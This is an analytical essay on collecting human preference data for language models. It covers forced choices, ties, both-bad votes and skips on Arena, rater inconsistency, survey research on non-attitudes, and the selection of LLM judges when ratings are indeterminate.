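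Nielsen and Rigotti are fairly favourable to forced choice overall. People rarely lacked a preference about these simple gambles, so forced choices probably approximate their tastes well. But when the gambles were more complex and ambiguous, 76 per cent of participants skipped at least once. Preference pairs are also less simple, and raters who compare two long answers may have even more trouble, though nobody in this experiment judged any text.

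### Both-bad votes

A both-bad option lets raters reject both responses. Arena, for example, has offered it alongside a tie. It is the natural answer when the question is which response is more helpful and neither helps.

If raters may reject both answers, they have to decide how good an answer must be, which a simple comparison doesn't require, and they will set that cut-off in different places. A rater with high standards might reject two necklace answers that everyone else would compare.

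A both-bad vote can also hide a preference. Suppose two responses both get a medicine's dose wrong, one by a little and the other by a factor of ten. A rater who clicks "both bad" is right, but the developer doesn't learn which mistake is worse. And if the question is which response is more harmful and both are harmless, raters would need a "both fine" option instead.

Meta avoided these problems in its safety data by asking raters both to choose a response and to label each response as safe or unsafe. After Meta left out pairs where the rater had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, only the chosen response was safe in 18 per cent of pairs, both were safe in 47 per cent, and both were unsafe in 35 per cent. When both responses were safe, the raters' reasons for choosing one may have had little to do with safety. Without the labels, these choices would look the same as choices of a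 safe response over an unsafe one. Labelling safety separately also preserved raters' choices between two unsafe responses, which a both-bad vote would have lost.

### Separate scores

Raters can also score each response separately, and the developer can then subtract one score from the other. If both responses get the lowest score for harmfulness, neither is harmful. If both get 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, they are roughly equal, though a rater may still prefer one. Raters who can't compare the two responses have no way to say so, because they still have to give each one a number.

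Developers often prefer comparisons because they believe that people compare responses more reliably than they score them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this belief on 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Their 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judged the same material in both formats at different times, with two annotators per pair. In one task they scored the quality of each response from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose A, B or neither and said whether the difference was small or large. The researchers deliberately didn't define "quality".

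| Measure of agreement between two annotators | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa, on scores or strength of preference | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same preference (A, B or neither) | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa, on preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit when annotators nearly agree. Dsouza and Kovatchev filled in the lower two rows for separate scores by working out which response each annotator had scored higher. Neither format was clearly better, and they conclude that there is no evidence that comparisons give better data. The study used one group of students and two annotators for each pair, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

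The researchers also compared each annotator's scores with her own direct choices. The scores and choices implied the same preference only 60 per cent of the time, hardly more often than two different annotators made the same direct choice. The gap was wider on weighted kappa, which was 0.50 between one annotator's scores and choices and 0.40 between two annotators' direct choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. That is possible, since a rater who sees a response on its own may not notice what it leaves out. But no annotator did the same task twice, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency.

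The pairs that caused strong disagreement also changed with the format, and the two sets overlapped by only about a quarter. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that difficulty depends more on the format than on the pair. With two annotators per pair, however, chance could explain much of the mismatch.

### Response sets

Instead of picking one answer, a rater can select every answer she considers reasonable. Similarly, in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most people's choices came close to fitting a single ranking with some ties, usually more than three. This fit across many menus suggests that people were indifferent between the tied items. If a person had chosen two items from just one menu, she could equally have been unable to compare them.

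In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a related format to show what developers lose when they keep only one winning response. Their opening example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. Both 1957 and 1963 can be acceptable answers, because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 but Malaysia in its wider form dates from 1963. Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to prompts based on local online discussions. Three participants saw each prompt with three responses and marked each response as acceptable or not.

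For 85 of the 107 prompts, or 79 per cent, a majority accepted two or more responses. Keeping only the response with the most approvals would discard the others and distort how popular they were. By that count, response A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, but majorities accepted A for 79 prompts, B for 80 and C for 73. B also received more approvals in total than A, 220 against 212, so much of A's lead probably comes from how ties for first place were broken.

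The 79 per cent mainly shows that participants accepted responses readily. They accepted 625 of 963 responses, or about 65 per cent. If each judgment had been an independent draw with a 65 per cent chance of approval, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The figure doesn't establish Chua and colleagues' claim that participants held distinct and coherent views. The short reasons participants wrote are better evidence for that claim, and some connect a discarded response to a sensible local or practical concern.

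Accepting two responses is also different from having no preference between them. A participant might find both dates acceptable and still think 1957 is the better answer. The researchers would have had to ask for a comparison as well to learn about such a preference.

### How a forced answer can mislead

Developers who want a language model to replace human raters usually test several candidate judges on items that people have already rated, then pick the judge whose answers match people's most often. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that this method can select the wrong judge if people had to give one answer when they thought more than one was reasonable.

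In their model, each rater has a stable response set, which contains the answers she would consistently endorse if she worked carefully. Lapses of attention may add or remove an answer. If more than one answer remains, a forced choice makes her select one of them. In symbols:

forced-choice shares = F(E θ*)

θ* is the share of raters with each stable response set, E is the probability of each kind of lapse, and F is the probability that a rater with a given response set selects each answer.

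Suppose 100 raters have to say whether a comment is toxic. Ten think only "yes" is reasonable, 40 think only "no" is, and 50 think both are. Assuming no one answers by mistake, the comment gets 10 "yes" answers if none of those 50 choose "yes", 35 if half do, and 60 if all do. The same opinions can therefore produce a 90% majority for "no" or a 60% majority for "yes".

A developer also can't tell from the answers how sure each rater was. A result of 35 "yes" answers out of 100 may come from these raters, or from 35 people who are sure the comment is toxic and 65 who are sure it isn't.

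Now suppose that all 50 undecided raters say "no", so that only 10 per cent of the answers are "yes". The developer tests two judges by running each one many times. Judge X rates the same answers as reasonable as people do, in the same proportions, but answers "yes" whenever it rates both as reasonable, so 60 per cent of its answers are "yes". Judge Y rates only "yes" as reasonable in 10 per cent of runs and only "no" in the rest, so it matches the human answers perfectly and scores higher on the test. But 60 of the 100 raters thought that "yes" was a reasonable answer. If the developer wants to filter out comments that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, only Judge X makes the right decision.

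Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, with nine commercial language models as judges. They checked how well the selected judges filtered outputs and estimated how common a quality was. Judges selected with forced-choice ratings did up to 31 per cent worse than judges selected with response sets. (An early draft, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gave 34 per cent, based on five models and one toxicity dataset.)

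That is the worst case, and the effect varied by task. Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual test identified the best judge when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When the task was to rate the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 0.28 to the error in that estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

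The datasets contained only people's forced answers, so the researchers had to assume what fraction of people who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values based on the language models, which had answered in both formats. For fluency, the models' values ran from 0.1 to 0.53. The best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets until the assumed human value reached about 0.2 to 0.3. It is unknown whether real raters are above or below that level for these tasks, so the experiment can't show how often developers pick the wrong judge in practice. The researchers also assumed that all raters with the same response set have the same probability of choosing a given answer.

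To avoid the problem, Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" where possible, so that undecided raters don't have to choose, and otherwise collecting response sets, though these may take raters more effort. A developer who already has forced-choice data can collect both forced-choice answers and response sets for a small part of it. In their experiments, 100 paired ratings were enough to recover most of the benefit.

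This kind of "tie" means that either answer would be reasonable. That is useful for choosing a judge, but raters would choose "tie" both when two necklace responses were equally good and when they couldn't compare them. To tell those cases apart, a developer would still need to give raters a separate option to decline, as in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, or use a small-improvement test.

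## How often raters decline to pick a winner

The largest public record of people declining to choose comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models, and clicks one of four buttons to prefer either answer, call a tie, or reject both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) counted the outcomes of 1,795,852 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters called a tie 18.7 per cent of the time and rejected both answers 17.0 per cent of the time, so they picked a winner in only about 64 per cent of votes. If Arena had offered only A and B, and the same people had still voted, more than a third of its records would contain a preference the voter would rather not have stated.

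Two other studies of Arena give tie rates that seem to conflict with these. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) finds a median tie rate of 11.4 per cent, rising to 21.1 per cent for closely matched models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) finds ties in 35 per cent of votes between unrelated models, 43 per cent between two sizes of the same model and 44 per cent between two versions of the same model. Much of the difference comes from what each study counts as a tie and what it averages over.

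| Study | Tie rate | Are both-bad votes included? | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 18.7% | No (a further 17.0%) | Votes |
| Lee | 11.4%; 21.1% for close pairs | Not specified | Model pairs (median) |
| Bakshi and colleagues | 35% unrelated; 43–44% closely related | Almost certainly | Votes |

Bakshi and colleagues don't explicitly define a tie, but their 35 per cent tie rate for unrelated models almost certainly includes both-bad votes. They used the same public log as Chen and colleagues, where 18.7 per cent of all votes are plain ties and about 89 per cent are between unrelated models. If 35 per cent of the votes between unrelated models were plain ties, the overall rate would be at least 31 per cent. Ties and both-bad votes together make up 35.7 per cent of the log, which fits their figure.

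Lee takes the median tie rate over pairs of models, so a pair with 200 votes counts as much as one with 2,000. Suppose one pair has 900 votes, 40 per cent of them ties, and two others have 50 votes each, 10 per cent of them ties. Then 37 per cent of all votes are ties, but the median tie rate is 10 per cent.

The pairs in Lee's analysis were also unusually lopsided. He kept only the 34 pairs with at least 200 votes that picked a winner, and in the median pair the stronger model took about 82 per cent of those votes. Only about six pairs were closely matched, so the 21.1 per cent figure is rough.

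### Which comparisons end in a tie

Lee found more ties between models of similar strength, with a correlation of −0.575 between a pair's tie rate and its winning margin. But Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found almost no such effect in a dataset of 106,000 Arena votes. Draws were slightly rarer only among the most mismatched tenth of comparisons.

Tang and colleagues found that the prompt mattered more. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for prompts rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely for those rated 0 for subjectivity. If someone asks for the capital of France, both models will probably get it right, so the rater has little reason to prefer either answer.

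Arena's voters were more likely to pick a winner on the most subjective prompts, those rated 5, than on others. Even when the choice is a matter of taste, as with two poems, they usually pick the one they like better. A low tie rate is therefore poor evidence that a question has an objective answer, and it doesn't show that voters would make the same choice again.

The two studies may disagree about closeness partly because of both-bad votes. Draws made up 30 to 40 per cent of votes in the three datasets that Tang and colleagues used, which suggests that they counted both-bad votes as draws. Both-bad votes have little to do with how evenly matched the models are, so counting them would weaken any link between closeness and draws. Counting them could also hide an effect of prompt difficulty, if hard prompts produce fewer real ties but more pairs of bad answers. However, the correlation in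 Lee's data may not hold more widely, since it comes from only 34 pairs.

Similarity between answers seems to make ties more likely, apart from any effect of the gap between the models' scores. Among pairs with similar score gaps, Bakshi and colleagues found more ties between related models than between unrelated ones, except in one of the score-gap ranges they checked for versions of the same model. Pairs of models that worded their answers more alike also tied more often.

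Yet when people did choose between related models, they agreed on the winner more than the models' scores predicted. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of the votes that picked a winner, while their records against other models implied 60.3 per cent. Bakshi and colleagues favour the explanation that voters compare nearly identical responses on the few details that differ, and that one response is often plainly better on those details. A high tie rate therefore doesn't mean that the remaining votes are close to random. This may matter for training data, because developers often take both responses in a preference pair from the same model.

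The answer format can change the tie rate even when the responses stay the same. In an extreme example from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5 per cent of pairs tied. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied even though the study's reference standard favoured one response. When GPT-5 compared these responses directly, with a tie still allowed, it picked a winner 97.9 per cent of the time, with 78.5 per cent accuracy. Most of those ties came from coarse scoring rather than an inability to tell the responses apart. People may use a 100-point scale differently, but any rater who uses only a few scores will produce ties of this kind.

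### Did voters' standards rise?

A both-bad vote depends on how good the answers are and on how good the voter thinks an answer should be. Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two by studying models that didn't change. These were dated versions that companies promise to leave alone, and models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers compared each pair only with itself at different times, using 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

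The share of both-bad votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1 per cent. A simpler check used the fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The both-bad share rose in all fourteen, and the overall share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent.

Ties stayed level, so the extra both-bad votes replaced votes for a winner. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won as often at the end of the period as at the start, though it had lost some ground in 2023, when the site had far fewer votes. If voters had become careless, the stronger model's share should have drifted towards half.

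Across the whole site, the both-bad share hardly changed even though newer and better models kept arriving. It was 19.4 per cent in May 2023 and 20.6 per cent in August 2024. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as the technology improved, so an unchanged model looked worse over time.

Several other explanations were tested, including that fussier people had joined the site. But the both-bad share also rose within individual voters, by 1.90 points a month among the 24,508 who could be followed for at least a month. The log identifies voters by network address, so some of these "voters" may be several people sharing a connection. Voters who arrived later were also harsher on the same models, starting with their first vote.

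Another possibility is that companies quietly changed how they ran the models. Such a change would often alter the length of the answers, which the log records. Among pairs of models whose answers stayed about the same length, both-bad votes still rose by 1.16 points a month.

Harder prompts are the most serious alternative explanation for the rise. As people learn what AI can do, they may give it harder tasks, and the same model would then fail more often even if raters' standards stayed the same. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, length and type of prompt and for seven difficulty tags, the monthly rise fell only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. On easy, single-question prompts in English, it was 1.30 points.

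These adjustments are weaker than they look, because all the prompt features the researchers measured together explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in votes on a given pair. The log doesn't contain the prompts themselves, and a request for a wedding speech might become much more demanding without changing its tags. Harder requests could also produce several of the study's most striking results. They could make the same voter seem harsher over time, make newcomers who had used AI elsewhere seem harsher from the start, and make all the models seem to decline together.

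The researchers estimated how large such a hidden change would have to be to remove the trend entirely. If hidden features of the prompts biased the trend as much as the measured ones did, all prompt features together would have to explain about twelve times as much of the variation as the measured features do. Harder prompts are therefore unlikely to account for the whole rise, but they could account for a fair part of it.

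Voters may have changed their behavior without changing their standards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people may have started reading more closely and noticing more faults. Familiarity with the buttons may matter too, since people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than others voting in the same month. The study is good evidence that people became harder to satisfy, but weaker evidence that they would have rejected an identical answer more often. Researchers would need to have people rate the same saved answers at intervals to show that, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

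Votes that both answers are bad have become less common among the strongest models. AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026) reports a talk by Peter Gostev of Arena, who looked only at votes between the top 25 models. Voters rejected both answers 17 to 20 per cent of the time before reasoning models appeared, about 12 per cent of the time after OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, and about 9 per cent most recently. On software questions from experts, the rate fell from 23.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 13 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

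This is consistent with the earlier rise, because Chen and colleagues held the models fixed, while here better models kept entering the top 25. Raters' standards may have levelled off, or they may have kept rising more slowly than the models improved. Gostev warns that users' prompts and expectations have also changed.

A both-bad vote from 2023 may not mean the same thing as one from 2024, which is a problem for developers. Chen and colleagues partly corrected for this by measuring the monthly drift on other models' pairs and subtracting it from a given model's results, which cut the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. This removes changes that affect all models at once, whether they come from standards or from prompts.

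### People who never answer

All these rates are shares of votes cast, and many more people may have read two answers and left without voting. The dataset that accompanies LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, has about 140,000 rows, each of them a vote, so it leaves these visitors out. Probably some couldn't decide and others had got what they came for. Enthusiasts cast a disproportionate share of the votes. In the log that Chen and colleagues studied, the most active 1 per cent of voters cast 22 per cent of the votes on unchanged models.

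Arena may also collect some votes from people with no preference. The site hides the models' names until someone votes, so a visitor who just wants to see the names might click A instead of "tie".

Paid raters can also abandon a task, or skip a pair if the developer allows it. Developers seldom publish how often this happens. None of the Arena studies above gives a skip rate, and Arena's four answer options don't include skipping. The closest measurement is Nielsen and Rigotti's 3 per cent, but that was for simple gambles, and raters of long chatbot answers may skip at a different rate.

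The meaning of a skip can also depend on when it comes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a system that occasionally interrupts users' conversations to ask for a comparison. Users can skip the comparison only before seeing the responses. After seeing them, they choose "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad".

Users who skip before reading the two responses can't be skipping because the responses are hard to compare, which protects the results from one kind of bias. But people who are in a hurry or in the middle of a delicate conversation may skip more than others, so the comparisons may still come from an unrepresentative set of users and topics. Users who read the responses and find them impossible to compare also have no way to indicate this except by closing the page.

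### How skipped pairs bias the result

Skips become a problem when raters skip some kinds of pair more often than others. Random skips would do little harm, because the developer would just have less data.

Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one on 1,000 pairs of responses. In 600 pairs the difference is easy to see, and raters prefer the new model's response in 70 per cent of them. The other 400 take careful reading, and raters who read them carefully would prefer the new model's response in only 40 per cent. Raters skip 10 per cent of the easy pairs and 60 per cent of the hard ones.

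| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| New model preferred, if raters judged every pair | 420 | 160 | 580 (58%) |
| Pairs that raters answer | 540 | 160 | 700 |
| New model chosen, in the answered pairs | 378 | 64 | 442 (63%) |

The developer would report that people prefer the new model 63 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 58. The general rule is:

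bias = share skipped × (new model's share in answered pairs − its share in skipped pairs)

Here raters skipped 30 per cent of pairs. The new model won 63.1 per cent of the pairs they judged and would have won 46.0 per cent of those they skipped, so leaving out the skipped pairs biases its win rate upwards by 0.30 × (63.1 − 46.0), or about 5 percentage points. Collecting ten times as many pairs in the same way would not change the bias.

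The developer can't calculate this bias from the answers alone, because they don't include the preferences in the skipped pairs. She can only set limits on the new model's true share of wins, which is 44 per cent if the old model would have won every skipped pair and 74 per cent if the new model would have won them all. She can't work out these limits unless she records how many pairs raters skipped.

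The example assumes that raters would have had a preference if they had looked harder. If they had none, there is no hidden figure of 58 per cent to recover, and the accurate result would be that people preferred the new model in 44 per cent of pairs, the old one in 26 per cent and neither in 30 per cent. A developer who reported only the 63 per cent would still overstate the new model's popularity, but in a different way.

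### Opinions about laws that don't exist

Forcing every rater to pick a winner avoids missing data, but it also produces answers from raters who have no preference. Opinion pollsters have measured how readily people answer questions when they have no opinion.

In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether they agreed that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. No such act existed, but about a third gave an opinion. The share fell sharply when interviewers first asked whether people had one.

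In *Public Opinion and Public Ignorance* (1980), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people about real legislation that hardly anyone had heard of, including the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978. About 30 per cent gave an opinion when the interviewer didn't mention "don't know" as a possible answer, compared with about 10 per cent when the interviewer did.

Many of these people seemed to guess from a law's name what it would do and then give a sensible opinion about that, so Schuman and Presser didn't think the answers were random. Someone worried about rising prices might favour a "monetary control" bill because it sounds like a measure against inflation. That answer shows a real attitude towards inflation rather than towards the bill.

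A rater who has to say which of two harmless answers about a necklace is more harmful may likewise answer a different question instead. But people in the survey experiments could say "don't know" even when nobody offered it, because an interviewer writes down whatever they say, and most of them did. A rater with two buttons has to pick an answer to finish the task, so the third of survey respondents who gave opinions about an imaginary law can't be used to estimate how many forced choices reflect no real preference.

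### Does a "no opinion" option help?

The survey experiments seem to clearly support adding a no-opinion option. It removes about two-thirds of the opinions about obscure laws, and people who know nothing about a subject no longer have to pretend to have one. The same reasoning supports letting raters skip.

The argument against offering a "no opinion" option is that some people will use it to save themselves work. Jon Krosnick calls this satisficing, or settling for a good enough answer instead of working out the best one. Someone who has a view but would need a minute to work it out may say she has no opinion.

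Krosnick and colleagues, in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), tested the two accounts with nine experiments in three household surveys. People were more likely to choose "no opinion" if they had less education, if the question came late in the survey, and if they put little effort into answering. They also chose it more often when answering in secret than when answering aloud. Lack of knowledge could explain the effect of education, but it can't easily explain why similar questions drew more "no opinion" answers later in the survey.

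Krosnick and colleagues then tested whether leaving out the "no opinion" option lowers the quality of the answers. If the option mainly removes meaningless answers, people surveyed without it should be less consistent from one interview to the next and less responsive to changes in the question that ought to matter. The researchers found no such loss of quality. Apparently, many of the people who would have chosen "no opinion" did have opinions, which the survey would have missed if it had offered the option.

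These results are compatible with the experiments on obscure laws, because the questions were different. Hardly anyone could have a real opinion about the Public Affairs Act, so almost every "no opinion" was accurate. Many people have at least a partial view on an ordinary public issue. Preference data contains both kinds of question. A rater who knows no chemistry can't judge two explanations of a reaction, but she can probably choose between two ways of declining an invitation if she reads them carefully.

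How raters are paid also affects how often they skip. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants don't seem to have skipped out of laziness, but the study's payment rule rewarded honest skips. Raters have a reason to skip the longest responses if a skip pays as much as an answer, and a reason to guess if it pays nothing.

A developer who records skips can look for signs of why raters skip. If raters skip more towards the end of a session, or skip long responses within seconds, they are probably saving effort. If different raters skip the same pairs after spending time on them, those pairs are probably hard to judge. To find out whether raters have real preferences about the pairs they skipped, the developer could ask them to choose a winner in a random sample of those pairs, then ask again a week later and see whether their choices match.

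## What raters do when they have no settled preference

A rater who doesn't lean towards either necklace answer still has to click A or B in a forced choice, so her click must come from something other than a preference she already holds. Political scientists and psychologists have studied such answers since the 1960s. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, apply their research to preference data. (This is the final version of *Position*.)

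### Where the answer comes from

A rater with no settled preference may answer more or less at random. Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions on different occasions. On many issues, many people's earlier answers barely predicted their later ones. Converse concluded that these people had answered without having an opinion, and he called their answers non-attitudes. Some of the opinions about the imaginary Public Affairs Act were probably non-attitudes too.

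A rater with no settled preference may build one while answering, as Paul Slovic described in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). Much of the evidence comes from people whose answers conflict when a question changes form. Someone may choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, then put a higher price on the second. If she had a settled ranking, she should have given the same order both times. People also choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90 per cent survival rate than when it is described as having a 10 per cent mortality rate.

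The political scientist John Zaller suggested in 1992 how this might work. People hold many considerations that point in different directions, and they answer according to the ones that come to mind. Suppose three-quarters of a rater's thoughts about the necklace answers favour the short one, and she goes by whichever thought comes first. If she sees the pair twice, her choices will match 62.5 per cent of the time:

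chance of a match = p² + (1 − p)² = 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

Each choice reflects something she cares about, but a single choice doesn't show what she would have cared about on another day.

Finally, a rater may take a shortcut. Jon Krosnick set out a theory of such shortcuts, which he called satisficing, in a 1991 paper. To answer a question carefully, a person has to work out what it means, recall what is relevant, combine this into a judgment, and fit the judgment to the available answers. People who are tired, bored or facing a hard question rush or skip some of these steps. A rater might pick the longer response, or the first one that looks acceptable.

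People may not know that they are using a shortcut. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences between the stockings.

These accounts predict different things if the rater sees the same pair again:

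| How she answers | Her choice a week later | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| At random | The same about half the time | Chance |
| By building a preference | The same if similar considerations come to mind | New wording or a different answer format |
| By a shortcut | Often the same | Swapping the responses' positions or changing their lengths |
| From a settled preference | Usually the same | A real change in the responses or in her views |

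A repeat test can miss a shortcut, because a rater who always picks the longer response will look as reliable as one who thinks hard about every pair.

### Asking the same person again

In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants couldn't see their previous choices. The results differed between slight and strong preferences:

| First answer | Same response preferred three days later |
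|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Both together | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The test is too small to establish that strong preferences last longer than slight ones, though it would make sense if they did. The difference between the two groups is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 22 points. The overall figure of 68 per cent has a margin of about 11 points, and probably more because all the judgments came from ten people.

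Even an exact agreement rate of 68 per cent could arise in very different ways. Raters might lean moderately towards one response in every pair, each picking her favoured response 80 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Or they might have a firm preference on 36 per cent of pairs and choose at random on the rest (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68). A developer could recover a preference on every pair in the first case by asking often enough, but in the second case most pairs have no preference to recover.

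A third round of judgments wouldn't separate the two, since both predict that a rater will give the same answer all three times on 52 per cent of pairs. With four rounds the predictions would differ, at 41 and 44 per cent, but detecting such a small gap would require a great many pairs. These calculations also assume that the rater always picks a side, but participants could answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may be ties rather than reversals.

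The participants had good reason to care about their answers, because they were judging responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT themselves. The researchers had also selected pairs that differed substantially. A paid rater comparing two similar answers to a stranger's question may well be less consistent.

People change their answers to ordinary surveys too. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 people answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. They gave the same answer 80 per cent of the time on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and 58 per cent of the time on a personality questionnaire. In games involving money, they made the same choice 53 per cent of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with 68 per cent, because the number of possible answers varies.

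The personality results show that unstable answers can still produce a stable measurement when combined. Broad trait scores calculated from the 44 answers had a correlation of 0.88 between the two occasions. Similarly, a developer might learn from a rater's many choices that she generally likes brevity, even if her vote on any one pair is unreliable.

Consistency also depends on how contentious the question is. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), 52 people judged moral scenarios, some of which were repeated. Averaged across controversial and uncontroversial scenarios, most people gave the same response over 90 per cent of the time. On the controversial ones alone, individual consistency ranged from 50 to 100 per cent, and only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

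A rater may know what she wants from an assistant without knowing which response comes closest to it. For the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people in 75 countries described how they wanted AI to behave and then rated responses from language models. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of them two years later. Of these, 92 per cent agreed that their old descriptions still reflected their preferences, though almost half made edits, mostly small.

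Participants were less consistent about particular models than about principles they had written themselves, even within one session. Each participant talked to four unnamed models, then rated and ranked them. The model with the highest rating was also ranked first in 68.8 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. This difference doesn't prove that principles are more stable than choices, because it is easier to agree with a statement one has written than to reproduce a judgment in another format.

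### Identical responses, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in the original PRISM data. Participants had placed each response on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" rather than choosing between A and B. The software converted each placement into a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see.

The researchers found 683 cases where the same person had rated nearly identical material twice. In 136 of them (19.9 per cent), the two scores differed by at least 15 points, with an average gap of 34. Only 65 of those 136 cases had identical prompts and responses, and in 44 of those 65 the responses also came from the same model. The researchers read and classified these 44 exact repeats.

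| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Mistake in doing the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

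The 57 per cent is a share of repeats that the researchers selected for their large gaps, so it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among all repeated ratings, let alone all PRISM ratings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the paper that introduced the data, found that when one participant rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, the scores differed by 5.8 points on average. When different participants rated the same response to the same prompt, the average difference was 35.4 points, though this came from 40 cases. Most people were apparently fairly consistent, while a minority of repeats produced very large gaps.

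An appendix to the study by Ghafouri and colleagues reports a far higher rate of inconsistency, about 55 per cent of 43,933 pairs. The rate is nearly the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones. This wider count probably includes different responses to the same prompt, which people should score differently.

The classification depends on the researchers' judgment, because they called a case a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't think of a preference someone might plausibly hold about the material. Eighteen of the 25 non-attitudes involved greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries, and the other seven involved factual questions. None of the four cases about contested values was classified as a non-attitude. This doesn't fit well with the paper's argument that missing preferences are especially common on value-laden questions, although four cases are too few to settle the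 matter.

Some large gaps may also have ordinary explanations. A rater might give a polite greeting 100 because nothing is wrong with it, or 50 because nothing about it is special, and both readings fit the scale. In the opening turn of a conversation, PRISM participants saw up to four responses together, so a plain greeting might score higher beside poor replies than beside lively ones. The researchers matched prompts, responses and models, but the same reply could still have come after different earlier conversations.

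A rater's scores can change from day to day even when her choices between responses stay the same. Suppose she gives two responses 87 and 70 on Monday, then 54 and 37 on Friday because she is in a harsher mood. Both scores have fallen by 33 points, but she would pick the same response on both days.

### Similar requests, different harm ratings

The second dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues used was *PluriHarms*. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 (completely harmless) to 100, and deliberately included many borderline requests.

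Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar requests. They found seven and judged three to be the same request in different words. Across these three pairs, 16.7 per cent of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm ratings | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
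| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding safety controls in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The averages suggest that raters reacted differently to the last two pairs. On the reactor requests, they tended to agree on which wording was more harmful. One request mentions rapidly increasing reactivity and ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximising power output, which may sound less like sabotage. On the app requests, the averages are almost equal, so the large differences in individual raters' scores went in both directions. That looks more like instability, though one request includes a promise not to exploit the weaknesses and the other asks for detailed steps. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the paper acknowledges that others might disagree.

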